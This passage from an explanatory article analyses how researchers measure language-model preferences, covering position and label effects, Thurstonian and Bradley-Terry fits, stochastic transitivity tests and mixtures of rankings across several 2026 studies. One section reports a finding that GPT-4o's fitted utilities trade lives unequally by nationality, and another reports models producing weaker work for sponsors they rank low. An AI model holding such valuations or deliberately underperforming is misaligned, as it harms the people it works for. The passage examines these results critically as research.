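| x listed first | 3 | −1 |
| x listed second | 1 | −3 |

The merit gap is the average of the four cells, which is 0 here. The position effect is half the difference between the row averages, or 1, and the label effect is half the difference between the column averages, or 2. The usual format produces only the 3 and the −3, which combine the position and label effects.

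Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's fitted utilities correlated strongly across label pairs such as Red/Blue and 1/2. This is weak evidence about close pairs because, as with their temperature check, outcomes that differ greatly can dominate the correlation.

### A procedure for close pairs

1. **Use both orders.** Collect the same number of answers in each order, report them separately, and calculate the merit gap from the log-odds. If the model gives the same letter every time, read the logits or treat the result as inconclusive.
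2. **Change the labels.** Include the reversed labels from the four-version design and at least one set with no natural order, such as random codes.
3. **Add identical-option controls.** Compare x with x and y with y, using the same wording, labels and temperature as the real question. The controls show what a certain tie looks like for this model and prompt.
4. **Paraphrase the question.** Rewording can change the position effect itself. In Buchanan and Foster's tests, switching to a compact layout raised Ministral 3 8B's reflexivity from 0.09 to 0.72, while another rewording lowered Gemma 2 9B's from 0.80 to 0.17. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) also found that nearly identical instructions could strengthen or weaken a model's biases.

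The evaluator should calculate the merit gap separately for each wording, because gaps of 1 and −1 average to zero even though the model favours a different option under each wording. It is reasonable to call a pair a near-tie if the whole 95% interval for the gap lies between −0.2 and 0.2 under every wording, which corresponds to choice probabilities between 45% and 55%. Incomparable options can meet this standard as easily as equally good ones. Confirming an exact tie takes about 380 answers per wording, or about 915 if position adds 2 to the log-odds, because answers that nearly always go one way carry less information about the merits.

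## Fitting a Thurstonian or other random-utility model to the choices

Answers about a single pair are consistent with several explanations, so researchers collect answers about many pairs and fit one random-utility model to all of them. If a single set of values also predicts choices on pairs left out of the fit, the choices have structure that coin tosses would lack. How much researchers can learn from this about close pairs depends on how they score the predictions.

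### The Thurstonian and Bradley-Terry formulas

A Thurstonian model draws each option's value from a normal distribution with its own mean μ and standard deviation σ. The draws are independent, so the difference between two of them is also normal, and

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal draw falls below z. A Bradley-Terry model gives each option a fixed score θ and uses the same curve as softmax:

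P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θx − θy)))

*Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) treats the equal-variance Thurstonian model and the Bradley-Terry model as two versions of one formula. In both, the probability of choosing one option over another depends only on the gap between their values, but the noise in that gap is normal in the Thurstonian model and logistic in the Bradley-Terry model. Sampling a one-token answer in effect adds Gumbel noise to each option's logit, and the difference between two independent Gumbel draws is logistic, so the Bradley-Terry model matches the sampling noise exactly, while the Thurstonian model approximates it.

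Suppose a language model picks x over y 69% of the time and y over z 69% of the time. In a Thurstonian model with equal variances, each rate implies a gap of about half a standard deviation, because Φ(0.5) is 0.69. The two gaps add up to 1, so the model predicts that x beats z with probability Φ(1), or 84% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry model, each rate implies log-odds of 0.8, and the total of 1.6 gives 83%. Telling these predictions apart would take about 20,000 answers, even if the first two rates were known exactly. The difference matters more when the rates are extreme. If both are 98%, the Thurstonian model predicts that z beats x once in about 50,000 answers, while the Bradley-Terry model predicts once in about 2,400.

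The prediction is much weaker if each option can have its own variance. The model then has three means and three standard deviations to adjust, so it can fit the two rates of 69% together with any rate above 69% for x over z.

It is also unclear what the separate variances represent in a language model. The sampler adds the same amount of noise to every token, so a variance specific to one option must have another source. It may reflect logit gaps that don't fit on one scale, or the averaging of answers over different prompts. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) points out that an average of several Thurstonian models need not be Thurstonian, and researchers take such an average whenever they combine two orders of presentation.

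Chawla and colleagues add a parameter for arbitrary choices, because language models sometimes state that they are picking at random. With probability α the model tosses a fair coin, and otherwise it follows the Bradley-Terry rule:

P(x over y) = α/2 + (1 − α) / (1 + exp(−(θx − θy)))

If α is 0.2, no pair can split more unevenly than 90–10. Within a ranking, α is the same for every pair, so it describes occasional lapses better than incomparability, which should affect only some pairs.

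Buchanan and Foster use fewer parameters. They assume that a portfolio's value is a quadratic function of its return and risk, whose only unknown is the language model's risk aversion. They also fine-tuned an open model towards preset levels of risk aversion, and its choices matched the targets closely, so training can evidently produce choices of this form. But a single figure for risk aversion implies a fixed rate at which return makes up for risk, and a chooser who finds the portfolios incomparable has no such rate.

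### Estimating the values

The usual method is maximum likelihood, which looks for the values that make the recorded answers most probable. For each pair, the analyst counts how often x beat y and how often y beat x, then maximises

sum over pairs of [wins of x × ln P(x over y) + wins of y × ln P(y over x)]

The fitted values are a compromise whenever no single scale fits the answers. Suppose 100 answers per pair give the rates in the first column. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are then about 0.40 for x, 0 for y and −0.40 for z.

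| Pair | Observed | Fitted |
|---|---|---|
| x over y | 69% | 60% |
| y over z | 69% | 60% |
| x over z | 60% | 69% |

Every fitted rate is off by about nine percentage points. If the Bradley-Terry model were true, a mismatch this large would occur in about one in a thousand experiments. Yet the option chosen more often has the higher fitted score in all three pairs.

Choices don't determine the utility scale's zero point or unit. Adding 5 to every mean, or doubling every mean and standard deviation, leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged. Analysts therefore set both by convention, for example by making the means average zero and setting every standard deviation to 1. Under that convention, if one option is chosen over another 69% of the time, their means differ by 0.7. The gap is 0.5 if the analyst instead sets the standard deviation of the difference to 1, and 0.8 in the Bradley-Terry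 model. Utilities from different papers therefore can't be compared directly.

The zero point of the utility scale is arbitrary, so a negative utility doesn't mean the model dislikes an outcome. Cattelan notes that two people can make identical choices even if one likes every option and the other dislikes them all.

If an option wins or loses every comparison, its best utility estimate is infinite. Penalising extreme values makes the estimate finite, but its size then depends partly on the penalty.

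The method can work well on people. In Cattelan's example, 303 students in Vienna chose between universities for a semester abroad. If "no preference" counts as half a vote for each side, London got 66% of the votes against Paris, and Paris got 72% against Stockholm. A Thurstonian model with equal variances predicts from those figures that London would get 84% against Stockholm, and it got 86%.

### Fitting utilities to 500 outcomes

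Mazeika and colleagues fitted a Thurstonian model, with a separate variance for each option, to the choices of 18 open and five proprietary language models. They usually collected ten answers per prompt.

Their 500 outcomes form too many pairs to test them all cheaply, so they chose pairs adaptively:

1. They began with a random set of pairs in which every outcome appeared equally often, and fitted the model to the answers.
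2. Among the pairs they had not yet asked about, they looked for those whose fitted means were close and whose outcomes had appeared in few comparisons so far.
3. They asked about a batch of these pairs, refitted the model and repeated the process.

This procedure was more accurate than choosing the same number of pairs at random. An optional last step fills in unasked pairs with the fitted model's confident predictions, then refits the model. An analyst who wants to test the fitted model should skip that step, since the model's predictions can't be evidence against it.

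To test the fit, Mazeika and colleagues reduced the answers for each held-out pair to a single winner and checked whether the fitted utilities predicted it. Accuracy rose steadily as the language models became more capable. The researchers also drew random sets of three outcomes and estimated the chance of a cycle, in which x beats y, y beats z and z beats x. This chance fell below 1% in the largest models.

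Several further results depend on these utilities. Simple readouts of a model's internal activity predicted the fitted means and variances, and did so better in larger models. In larger models, a gamble's fitted utility was also closer to the average utility of its possible results. When models answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

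The best-known result concerns exchange rates between lives. For each country, Mazeika and colleagues fitted the curve

utility of saving N lives = a × ln N + b

and worked out which numbers of lives had equal utility. They report that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. The logarithm can turn a modest preference into a large ratio. If a were 0.2 for both countries and every σ were 1, a model that chose the Japanese lives 63% of the time at equal numbers would have an exchange rate of ten to one. The calculation also returns a rate for any two countries, including a pair the model does not rank, because the fit has already placed both on one scale.

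### Newer models and a simpler fit

In *How AI Systems Think About Education*, Autenrieth (2026) asked GPT-5.1 to compare all 10,296 possible pairs of 144 descriptions of how an AI system might behave in teaching, five times in each order. The fitted utilities predicted the winner in 92.79% of pairs, and only 22 of 10,000 random triples formed a cycle. These figures describe the full set of pairs, not a held-out part. Autenrieth interprets strongly negative utilities as rejection, but the utility scale has no fixed zero point, so they show only that a description ranks well below the others.

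Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, used a simpler version to measure damage from training. They set every standard deviation to 1, which left only the means to fit. They fitted these to the probabilities of the answer tokens for 12,500 comparisons among 500 items, and using probabilities instead of sampled answers removes sampling error. They summarised each fit by its decisiveness, the average of |2P − 1| over pairs, where P is the fitted choice probability. An even split scores 0 and a certain choice scores 1, and they report the average on a scale of 0 to 100.

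The study examined how to give a chat model new beliefs by training it on invented documents. Direct training of the finished Qwen3-14B lowered its decisiveness from 65 to 33. Training an earlier version and transferring the change in weights to the finished model left decisiveness at 45. For Llama-3.3-70B, decisiveness was 85 before training, 42 after direct training and 73 after the transfer.

Nutter and colleagues treat decisiveness as a measure of coherence, but it also depends on how far apart the fitted utilities are. A pair with a fitted probability of 0.9 scores 80. If training halved every fitted utility, the ranking would stay the same, but that pair would score 48. A lower score can therefore mean either that training scrambled the ranking or that it narrowed the gaps between utilities. Reporting how well the fitted probabilities match the observed ones, and whether the order of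 the items changed, would distinguish these cases.

### Preferred outcomes and better work

If fitted utilities describe goals, a model should presumably work harder for an outcome it ranks highly. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this with seven language models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They first fitted Thurstonian utilities in four domains. Three were about saving the lives of people of different religions, people of different nationalities, and animals of different species, and the fourth was about public policies. Accuracy on held-out choices averaged 94.4% and was never below 88.9%.

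The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese texts. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. In matched pairs of prompts, one outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking and the other from the bottom third. Three language models judged the entries without seeing which outcomes the prompts had named, and the researchers left out ties.

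| Difference between the two prompts | Win rate of the first | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Demand for maximum effort against no demand | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The high-ranked outcome made no reliable difference in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, but the demand for effort improved the work in 25. The models could therefore write better than they did by default, and the judges could detect the improvement.

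*Do LLMs Have Desires?*, an account of the same project, considers whether the differences in utility were too small. The win rate did not rise reliably with the utility gap, and even the prospect of saving 1,000 people did not produce better work than a prompt with no outcome. The one exception was at the largest gaps, where models seemed to write worse for policies they ranked very low.

A commenter objected that the models probably recognised the scenario as fake. The reply was that harmful outcomes in the same kind of prompt changed the models' work, and that their written reasoning rarely showed suspicion. The first point doesn't rule out the objection, because developers train models to avoid helping with things like bioweapons, and a model could write a worse essay for such a sponsor without believing that the sponsor exists.

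The experiment gives good reason not to assume that a fitted utility motivates the model. This is consistent with Mazeika and colleagues' finding about open questions, because naming a painting to save is still a choice between outcomes, while writing a better essay is not. But the experiment is not evidence that the ranking has gaps, since a person can rank every charity in a list and still write equally well for all of them.

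### Accuracy on lopsided pairs

Predicting winners is easy when most pairs have a clear favorite. In Autenrieth's data, all ten answers agreed for 73.9% of pairs. A fit that got these right and did no better than chance on the rest would predict the winner in 87% of pairs. The design makes such pairs common, because a third of the descriptions follow an educational principle and another third contradict it.

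Incomparable options are more likely to be among the pairs with split answers, where accuracy is least informative. In 9.9% of Autenrieth's pairs the answers split exactly 5–5, so there was no winner to predict. If the scoring gave these pairs a winner anyway, guessing on them would account for about 509 of the 742 total errors.

Many of those even splits probably come from the model favoring one position. Each order appears five times, so a model that always answers "A" splits 5–5. Among pairs that split between 3–7 and 7–3, about 47% were exactly 5–5. If the answers were independent and random, that share would be at most 28%.

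Accuracy also depends on which outcomes are compared. In Zhou and Ackerman's study, many outcomes were numbers of lives saved, so some comparisons were as easy as choosing between a large number and a small one. Policies, which had no such numbers, gave the lowest average accuracy of the four domains, 92.1%.

*Incoherent Values?* (2026) shows that a model's choices can fit a strong overall trend even when its preferences between neighbouring options are disordered. The study tested 16 model configurations on ladders of seven outcomes that vary by degree. Claude Opus 4.6 put two steps of the same ladder in the right order about 98% of the time. The study also compared every step with the same outside statements, expecting the preference for the step to rise along the ladder. A monotonic curve explained 93% of the variation on average across models, but the preference rose strictly at every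 step in only 59.5% of cases. Noise or near-certain answers could cause some of the failures, so they don't establish incomparability.

A more useful report would compare fitted and observed choice rates separately for pairs of options with similar fitted utilities. Mazeika and colleagues' adaptive procedure collects many such pairs, but ten answers per prompt are too few to judge most of them individually.

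### Decisive choices and missing preferences

*Utility Engineering* uses a model's confidence in its choices as a proxy for completeness. This proxy can wrongly classify complete preferences as incomplete if the model is often indifferent. It can also miss gaps in a model's preferences, because a forced choice makes the model answer whether or not it ranks the options. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that decisive preferences could still be "merely random arrangements", so they also check for cycles and test how well a utility function fits the choices, but those checks can miss gaps too.

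The person in the earlier example won't rank one job above another if it offers less pay or less free time. If pay and free time are unrelated, about half of all pairs of jobs are incomparable for her. If she always takes the better-paid job when she has to choose between two such jobs, her answers never vary or form a cycle, and a utility based on pay alone predicts all of them. She would score 100% on confidence and accuracy even though she doesn't rank about half of the pairs.

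Fitting a separate variance for each option can hide a gap in the model's ranking, even when its answers vary. Suppose x beats y 98% of the time, but z splits evenly with both. With equal variances, a z placed midway between them should lose to x about 85% of the time, so the fit would be clearly poor. If z's standard deviation is ten times that of the others, the predicted rate falls to 56%, which is too close to an even split to tell apart with ten answers. The analyst would then report that z has a noisy value midway between x and y, when the language model may not rank z against either of them.

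### How many gaps a good fit allows

If a model chooses between incomparable options nearly at random, a good fit is evidence against widespread incomparability, because utilities cannot predict random choices. If a share g of pairs were incomparable and the model settled each of them by coin toss, accuracy on held-out pairs could not exceed 1 − g/2, apart from luck. Zhou and Ackerman's average accuracy of 94.4% would then mean that at most about 11% of pairs were incomparable. The true share would have to be smaller, because weak preferences also cause some of the errors.

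The low rate of cycles supports the same conclusion. A rough calculation suggests that around 1% of triples in Autenrieth's data would have formed cycles if coin tosses had decided every pair that was neither unanimous nor tied. The observed rate was 0.22%, so many of the uneven splits probably follow the ranking too.

However, 11% of the pairs among 500 outcomes would still be about 14,000 pairs, enough for 28 outcomes to be incomparable with everything else on the list. The limit also depends on how the researchers score exact ties. If the model chooses between incomparable options by position, averaging over both orders turns those pairs into even splits, and a scoring rule that drops ties would leave them out of the accuracy figure.

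The limit disappears if someone uses a consistent rule to choose between incomparable options, as with the person who takes the better-paid job. She prefers that job on the reliable-choice definition, because she always picks it. On a definition that allows gaps, she has no preference and follows a rule because she has to answer. Her forced choices would be identical to those of someone who cares only about pay.

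## Testing whether noise around one ranking explains the inconsistencies

Fitted utilities can predict the winner of almost every pair and still get the choice rates wrong. In the earlier example, every fitted rate was off by about nine points. A more direct test is whether the rates meet conditions that must hold if any set of fixed scores produced them.

### Conditions on three choice rates

Suppose a model picks x over y at least half the time and y over z at least half the time. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) gives three standard limits on how often it may then pick x over z:

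- **Weak stochastic transitivity:** at least half the time.
- **Moderate stochastic transitivity:** more often than the smaller of the other two rates, unless all three are equal.
- **Strong stochastic transitivity:** at least as often as the larger of the other two rates.

The strong form implies the moderate form, which implies the weak form. The strong form holds when each option has a fixed score and the same noise applies to every option. The score gap between x and z is the sum of the gaps between x and y and between y and z, so it is at least as large as either, and a larger gap never lowers the choice rate.

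A mixture of orderings has to meet a different condition, the triangle inequality:

P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1

Suppose a model picks x over y 95% of the time and y over z 95% of the time. If its answers come from a mixture of rankings, 5% of the rankings don't put x above y and 5% don't put y above z. At least 90% must then do both, which means they put x above z. If the model picks x over z only 80% of the time, no mixture of rankings can explain its choices.

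| x over y | y over z | x over z | Weak | Moderate | Strong | Triangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 69% | Met | Met | Met | Met |
| 92% | 57% | 69% | Met | Met | Broken | Met |
| 60% | 60% | 55% | Met | Broken | Broken | Met |
| 60% | 60% | 45% | Broken | Broken | Broken | Met |
| 95% | 95% | 80% | Met | Broken | Broken | Broken |
| 80% | 80% | 20% | Broken | Broken | Broken | Broken |

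The rates of 60%, 60% and 45% form a cycle that a mixture can explain, while 95%, 95% and 80% satisfy weak transitivity but fit no mixture. Weak transitivity and the mixture condition therefore don't imply each other, as *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* also notes. The triangle inequality also means that if x beats y, y beats z and z beats x at the same rate, that rate can't exceed two-thirds in any mixture.

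For up to five options, some mixture of rankings can produce the choice rates whenever every set of three options meets the triangle inequality. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* used this to test people with damage to part of the frontal lobe, who chose between five items in each category. With six or more options, the rates must also meet other inequalities.

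Incomparable options can also break the strong form. In Ok and Tserenjigmid's example, the chooser always picks y over z, but picks x half the time when it is paired with either one. To meet the strong form, she would have to pick x over z every time. Her choices do meet the triangle inequality, exactly at its limit.

### Which models imply which conditions

| Source of the variation | Weak | Moderate | Strong | Triangle |
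|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, or Thurstonian with equal variances | Always | Always | Always | Always |
| Thurstonian with separate variances | Always | Always | Not always | Always |
| Independent noise with a different shape for each option | Not always | Not always | Not always | Always |
| Any random-utility model, including a mixture of orderings | Not always | Not always | Not always | Always |

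The second row of the earlier table comes from a Thurstonian model with separate variances. The means are 1 for x, 0 for y and −0.5 for z, and the standard deviations are 0.5, 0.5 and 3. The noise in z moves both comparisons involving z closer to 50%, so x beats z less often than x beats y.

Normal noise still guarantees the moderate form, even when the noise has a different variance for each option or is correlated between options. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) explains that in these models the choice rate rises with the difference in utility divided by a distance between the options. In a Thurstonian model, that distance is the standard deviation of the difference between the two draws.

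Other kinds of noise can violate even the weak form. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (Makhijani and Ugander, 2018) illustrates this with three dice. Die A has four 4s and two 0s, die B has six 3s, and die C has two 6s and four 2s. A beats B two-thirds of the time, and B beats C two-thirds of the time, but C beats A five times in nine. Each die has a single, independent distribution of values, so this is a random-utility model, yet its majorities form a cycle.

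Every random-utility model satisfies the triangle inequality because each set of randomly drawn utilities puts the options in some order. *Primary Facets Of Order Polytopes* (2015) credits Block and Marschak with showing in 1960 that, for paired choices, random-utility models and mixtures of rankings allow exactly the same choice rates. Choice rates alone therefore can't show whether choices come from a mixture of stable rankings or from a single set of values with unusual noise.

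### Testing seven open models

Chawla and colleagues tested the strong form on seven models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. The models answered four kinds of question, each with 50 items: which joke is funnier, which person a self-driving car should sacrifice, which American city has more people, and which radioactive isotope has the longer half-life. The car dilemmas came from the Moral Machine, a large study of people's judgments.

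For each task, the test uses all 19,600 sets of three items and orders the items in each set by average win rate. A set's deficit is how far the top item's win rate over the bottom item falls below the larger of the other two rates. If the top item beats the middle one 60% of the time, the middle beats the bottom 60% of the time, and the top beats the bottom 45% of the time, the deficit is 15 percentage points. The deficit is zero when the rates meet the strong form. The test statistic is the average deficit.

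Sampling error produces some deficit even when the true rates meet the strong form, so the team estimated how much to expect. They fitted a curve in which the choice rate never falls as the gap between two items' average win rates grows. They then simulated 1,000 sets of answers from this curve, with the same number of answers per pair as in the real data, and compared the simulated deficits with the observed deficit.

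The real deficit was significantly larger in nearly every combination of model and task. The team repeated the test separately for each of eight versions (four wordings, each in two orders of presentation), and all the reported results were still significant at the 5% level. The median excess across the eight versions ranged from 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations to 9.2 points for OLMo 3 7B on the Moral Machine, so a significant result can reflect a negligible violation.

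These findings are compatible with the low rates of cycles in studies of fitted utilities. Buchanan and Foster found perfect or nearly perfect transitivity in twelve models choosing between portfolios, but their index checks only which option in each pair the model is more likely to choose. A model that chooses A over B 60% of the time, B over C 60% of the time and A over C 55% of the time passes that check but violates strong stochastic transitivity, which requires it to choose A over C at least 60% of the time.

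### What the test rules out

Chawla and colleagues' test rules out models in which every option has a fixed score and independent noise from the same distribution. They take their results to rule out all random-utility models, on the grounds that all of them satisfy the strong form. But random-utility models with other kinds of noise can violate it, and the mixture they propose is itself a random-utility model. They also cite Mazeika and colleagues' Thurstonian fit as an example of the assumption they reject, but that fit gave each outcome its own variance, so it doesn't have to satisfy the strong form either.

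Even for models with identical noise, features of the questions could produce some of the violations. Suppose a model ranks z above y and y above x, with a gap of 1.5 in log-odds between neighbours, and the first slot adds 2. If x always appears before y and z, and y before z, the choices form a cycle:

| Pair, in order shown | Log-odds of choosing the first option | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| x, then y | −1.5 + 2 = 0.5 | 62% |
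| y, then z | −1.5 + 2 = 0.5 | 62% |
| x, then z | −3 + 2 = −1 | 27% |

The noise explanation assumes that the ranking never changes and that the noise is the same for every option. Repeating the test in only one order doesn't remove position effects and can even create violations. Averaging the rates over both orders removes a constant position effect, because the average still rises with the gap in scores. The team's main test does this, but it also averages over wordings, which may produce different rankings. A better control would average over both orders separately for each wording.

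The letters used to label the options could cause a similar problem. The published algorithm draws two random letters for each pair and keeps them for every version of the question. If a model tends to pick some letters more often, each pair gets its own small bias, which collecting more answers will not average out. For example, fixed scores might imply log-odds of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8, or rates of 60%, 60% and 69%. If the letters add 0.6 to the first two and subtract 0.6 from the last, the rates become 73%, 73% and 55%. The simulations include only sampling error, so the test would count this as a violation. Drawing new letters for every answer would turn the biases into ordinary noise.

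The fitted curve is also an approximation, which Chawla and colleagues derive for scores that lie close together. In a Bradley-Terry model, an option that scores 1 higher than another is chosen over it 73% of the time, wherever the two fall on the scale. But their average win rates will differ much more if many other options have similar scores than if none do, so the curve would predict different percentages in the two cases. Simulating answers from a Bradley-Terry model with realistic scores would show how often the test wrongly rejects such a model.

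### Violations on questions of fact

The city results show most clearly that a violation alone does not establish incomparability. Populations are numbers, so any two can be compared, yet all seven models violated the strong form on this task.

Some of these violations seem to come from confusion about particular cities, such as Denver, the 19th largest city in the United States. Chawla and colleagues fitted several rankings to the answers of DeepSeek-R1 14B. Two of the rankings put Denver third, almost level with New York, while the ranking with the most weight put it 41st of 50. Sets of three that included Denver violated the strong form 13.8% of the time, compared with an average of 5.7% for all cities.

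Difficult facts can cause larger violations than matters of taste. The excess deficit was larger for half-lives than for jokes in five of the six models with results for both. The Moral Machine dilemmas produced a larger excess than city populations in all seven models, but this may be because the dilemmas are harder or less familiar than the cities. A factual task of similar difficulty would be a better comparison.

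### Fitting several rankings

To explain the violations, Chawla and colleagues fitted a mixture of several Bradley-Terry rankings, each with its own scores and its own rate of coin tosses, αk. Each answer follows ranking k with probability πk:

P(x over y) = sum over k of πk × [αk/2 + (1 − αk) / (1 + exp(−(θkx − θky)))]

The fit allows up to five rankings and favours using only a few. The team summarised the weights with an effective number of rankings:

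effective number = exp(−sum over k of πk × ln πk)

The effective number of rankings is 2 for two equally weighted rankings and about 1.4 for a 90–10 split. The table shows the median excess deficit in percentage points, followed by the effective number of rankings.

| Model | City populations | Jokes | Half-lives | Moral Machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 1.7 / 2.2 | 1.2 / 2.0 | 1.9 / 2.0 | 2.6 / 3.9 |
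| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 1.7 / 3.0 | 2.4 / 1.6 | 2.1 / 4.1 | 7.8 / 4.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.1 / 1.0 | 1.1 / 3.1 | 3.1 / 1.0 | 3.3 / 1.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.4 / 1.0 | 2.8 / 1.0 | 4.1 / 1.0 | 8.6 / 1.9 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 6.3 / 4.9 | 5.8 / 3.5 | 7.7 / 1.0 | 9.2 / 2.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.0 / 3.0 | 3.8 / 1.9 | 5.5 / 4.5 | 3.9 / 2.8 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 0.02 / 1.1 | 1.7 / 1.0 | Not reported / 3.0 | 8.6 / 2.9 |

If separate rankings caused the violations, models with larger violations should usually need more rankings, but often they don't. On half-lives, OLMo 3 7B had the largest excess of any model but needed only one ranking, while DeepSeek-R1 14B had a much smaller excess and needed about four. On the Moral Machine, Gemma 4 31B broke the strong form by more than GPT-OSS 20B did, yet it was fitted with a single ranking. Something other than a mixture of rankings must be causing at least some of the violations.

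The higher counts are also uncertain. Two of them, at 4.9, are close to the maximum of five. In the team's tests on simulated answers, the method recovered one, two or three rankings well but did worse with five, especially when the rankings were similar. It also failed when coin tosses decided most answers. Four of the 28 fits for language models did not pass the team's checks for numerical convergence.

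Human answers to the Moral Machine are a useful comparison because they come from many people with different views. The fit gave 59% of the weight to a ranking that protects children and pregnant women, and 26% to one that protects law-abiding, high-status people. The single ranking for Gemma 4 31B resembled the more common human one, with a rank correlation of 0.68. Gemma 3 12B's rankings were harder to interpret; one protected pregnant women but sacrificed children in strollers.

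To check that the extra rankings weren't just fitting noise, Chawla and colleagues left out all the answers for a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted them from the rest. In most cases, the mixture predicted them at least as well as a single Bradley-Terry ranking, with or without coin tosses. The gains were largest for half-lives and the Moral Machine, and small or absent for jokes and populations. The team says the answers on those last two tasks come close to following one ranking, but by its own count, five of the seven models had more than one ranking on jokes and four did on populations.

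The mixture's better predictions are good evidence that a single Bradley-Terry scale leaves out some real structure. They don't show that the structure is a mixture, because Chawla and colleagues compared their model only with single-ranking models. They acknowledge that their method can't separate a mixture from correlated noise. If related items share noise, for instance, comparisons between them will be more consistent than comparisons with unrelated items. A Thurstonian model with separate variances or correlated noise would be a fairer comparison, and it predicts that the moderate form still holds.

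The fit can't show that a model switches between rankings either, because it uses only how many times each item beat each of the others. Qwen 2.5 14B answers without reasoning first, so its 4.5 rankings for half-lives must describe a pattern across pairs or prompts rather than a change from one repetition to the next.

### Testing exact choice probabilities

Wasson and colleagues gave each model pairs of one-sentence moral violations and had it choose the worse one. The violations covered seven principles: authority, emotional care, physical care, fairness, liberty, loyalty and sanctity. In one, a boy sets traps to kill stray cats; in another, an American ambassador jokes abroad about the stupidity of Americans. The researchers avoided sampling error by reading the probability of each choice from the first token.

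The sentences formed six groups by severity. Each group had one violation of each of the seven principles, giving 21 pairs per group. Testing five models on six groups in two orders gave 60 sets of choices, and the team checked each set against three standards. The loosest, weak stochastic transitivity, requires every majority to agree with one ranking. The second requires at least 90% agreement on every pair. The third requires some mixture of the 5,040 possible rankings to reproduce all 21 probabilities. The team tested this directly because the triangle inequality alone is not a sufficient test with seven options.

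| Model | One ranking, by majority | One ranking, at 90% | A mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Total | 36 of 60 | 8 of 60 | 13 of 60 |

Chance would produce far fewer than the 36 sets that follow one ranking. If coin tosses had decided the majority for each pair, only about 0.24% of sets would have followed one. But majorities can follow one ranking even when noise around fixed scores doesn't explain the choices. For example, they would do so if the model chose A over B 95% of the time, B over C 95% of the time, and A over C only 80% of the time.

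The mixture results are evidence against fixed scores. Every Bradley-Terry or Thurstonian model meets the conditions for a mixture, so the 47 sets that fit no mixture can't fit those models either. This rejection is broader than Chawla and colleagues' because it covers every random-utility model of the choices within a set.

However, the mixture test is very strict when probabilities have no sampling error. If a model chooses A over B 99.9% of the time and B over C 99.9% of the time, a mixture requires it to choose A over C at least 99.8% of the time, so a rate of 99% fails. One of Llama 4's sets fitted no mixture even though it agreed with a single ranking at 90% or more on every pair. Wasson and colleagues report only whether each set passed, so some of the 47 failures may be tiny. The distance from each set to the nearest mixture would be more informative.

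Position could also cause failures, since each set uses only one order of presentation. Reversing the order changed 26 of 30 results, though the changes varied in size. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek mostly moved a few principles by a place or two. Llama 4, Gemini and Grok produced a ranking in both orders in only five comparisons, and in each of those the second ranking was nearly the reverse of the first. For the most severe group, Grok ranked violations of liberty worst and loyalty least bad in one order, then loyalty worst and liberty least bad in the other. The second of these was Grok's only set to reach the 90% standard, so a set can meet that standard even when its ranking depends on the order of presentation.

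### Rankings that averaging creates

Many studies average a model's choices over different questions and orders before testing them. When Wasson and colleagues averaged the 12 sets from each model, the results looked much more coherent. Four of the five models now fitted both a single ranking and a mixture. All four ranked violations of physical care as the worst and violations of loyalty as the least bad, as most people did in an earlier study.

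Gemini's averaged ranking fitted a mixture, although none of the rankings from its 12 individual sets did. For Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking did not match the ranking from any individual set. The paper reports the same for GPT-5.2, but in its detailed results, GPT-5.2's ranking matched its averaged ranking in both orders of the fourth severity group.

Averaging makes a mixture easier to fit. If two sets of rates each fit a mixture, their average does too, because the average of two mixtures is also a mixture. But the average can fit even when neither set does. Suppose a model's rates are 95%, 95% and 80% in one order and 5%, 5% and 20% in the other. Neither set fits a mixture, but the average is 50% for every pair, which does. An evaluator who saw only the average would think the model ranked all three options equally.

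Averaging can also destroy a ranking. Wasson and colleagues give an example with two sets that each follow one ranking:

| | x over y | y over z | x over z |
|---|---|---|---|
| One set | 90% | 60% | 90% |
| Another set | 20% | 90% | 0% |
| Average | 55% | 75% | 45% |

The averages form a cycle, although neither set contains one. If the sets came from two wordings of a question, an analyst who pooled them might conclude that the model alternates between rankings, when each wording produces its own ranking.

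### Why the two studies disagree about mixtures

The two studies probably disagree about mixtures largely because they combine answers differently. Chawla and colleagues tested for violations within each wording and order, but fitted the mixture to answers pooled over all eight versions. Half of those versions gave the model a role, such as a professional comedian. If the role changes which jokes a model prefers, the pooled answers can fit a mixture of two rankings even though the model follows only one under each prompt. Wasson and colleagues found few mixtures when they kept their sets separate, but after averaging, most of their models fitted a mixture.

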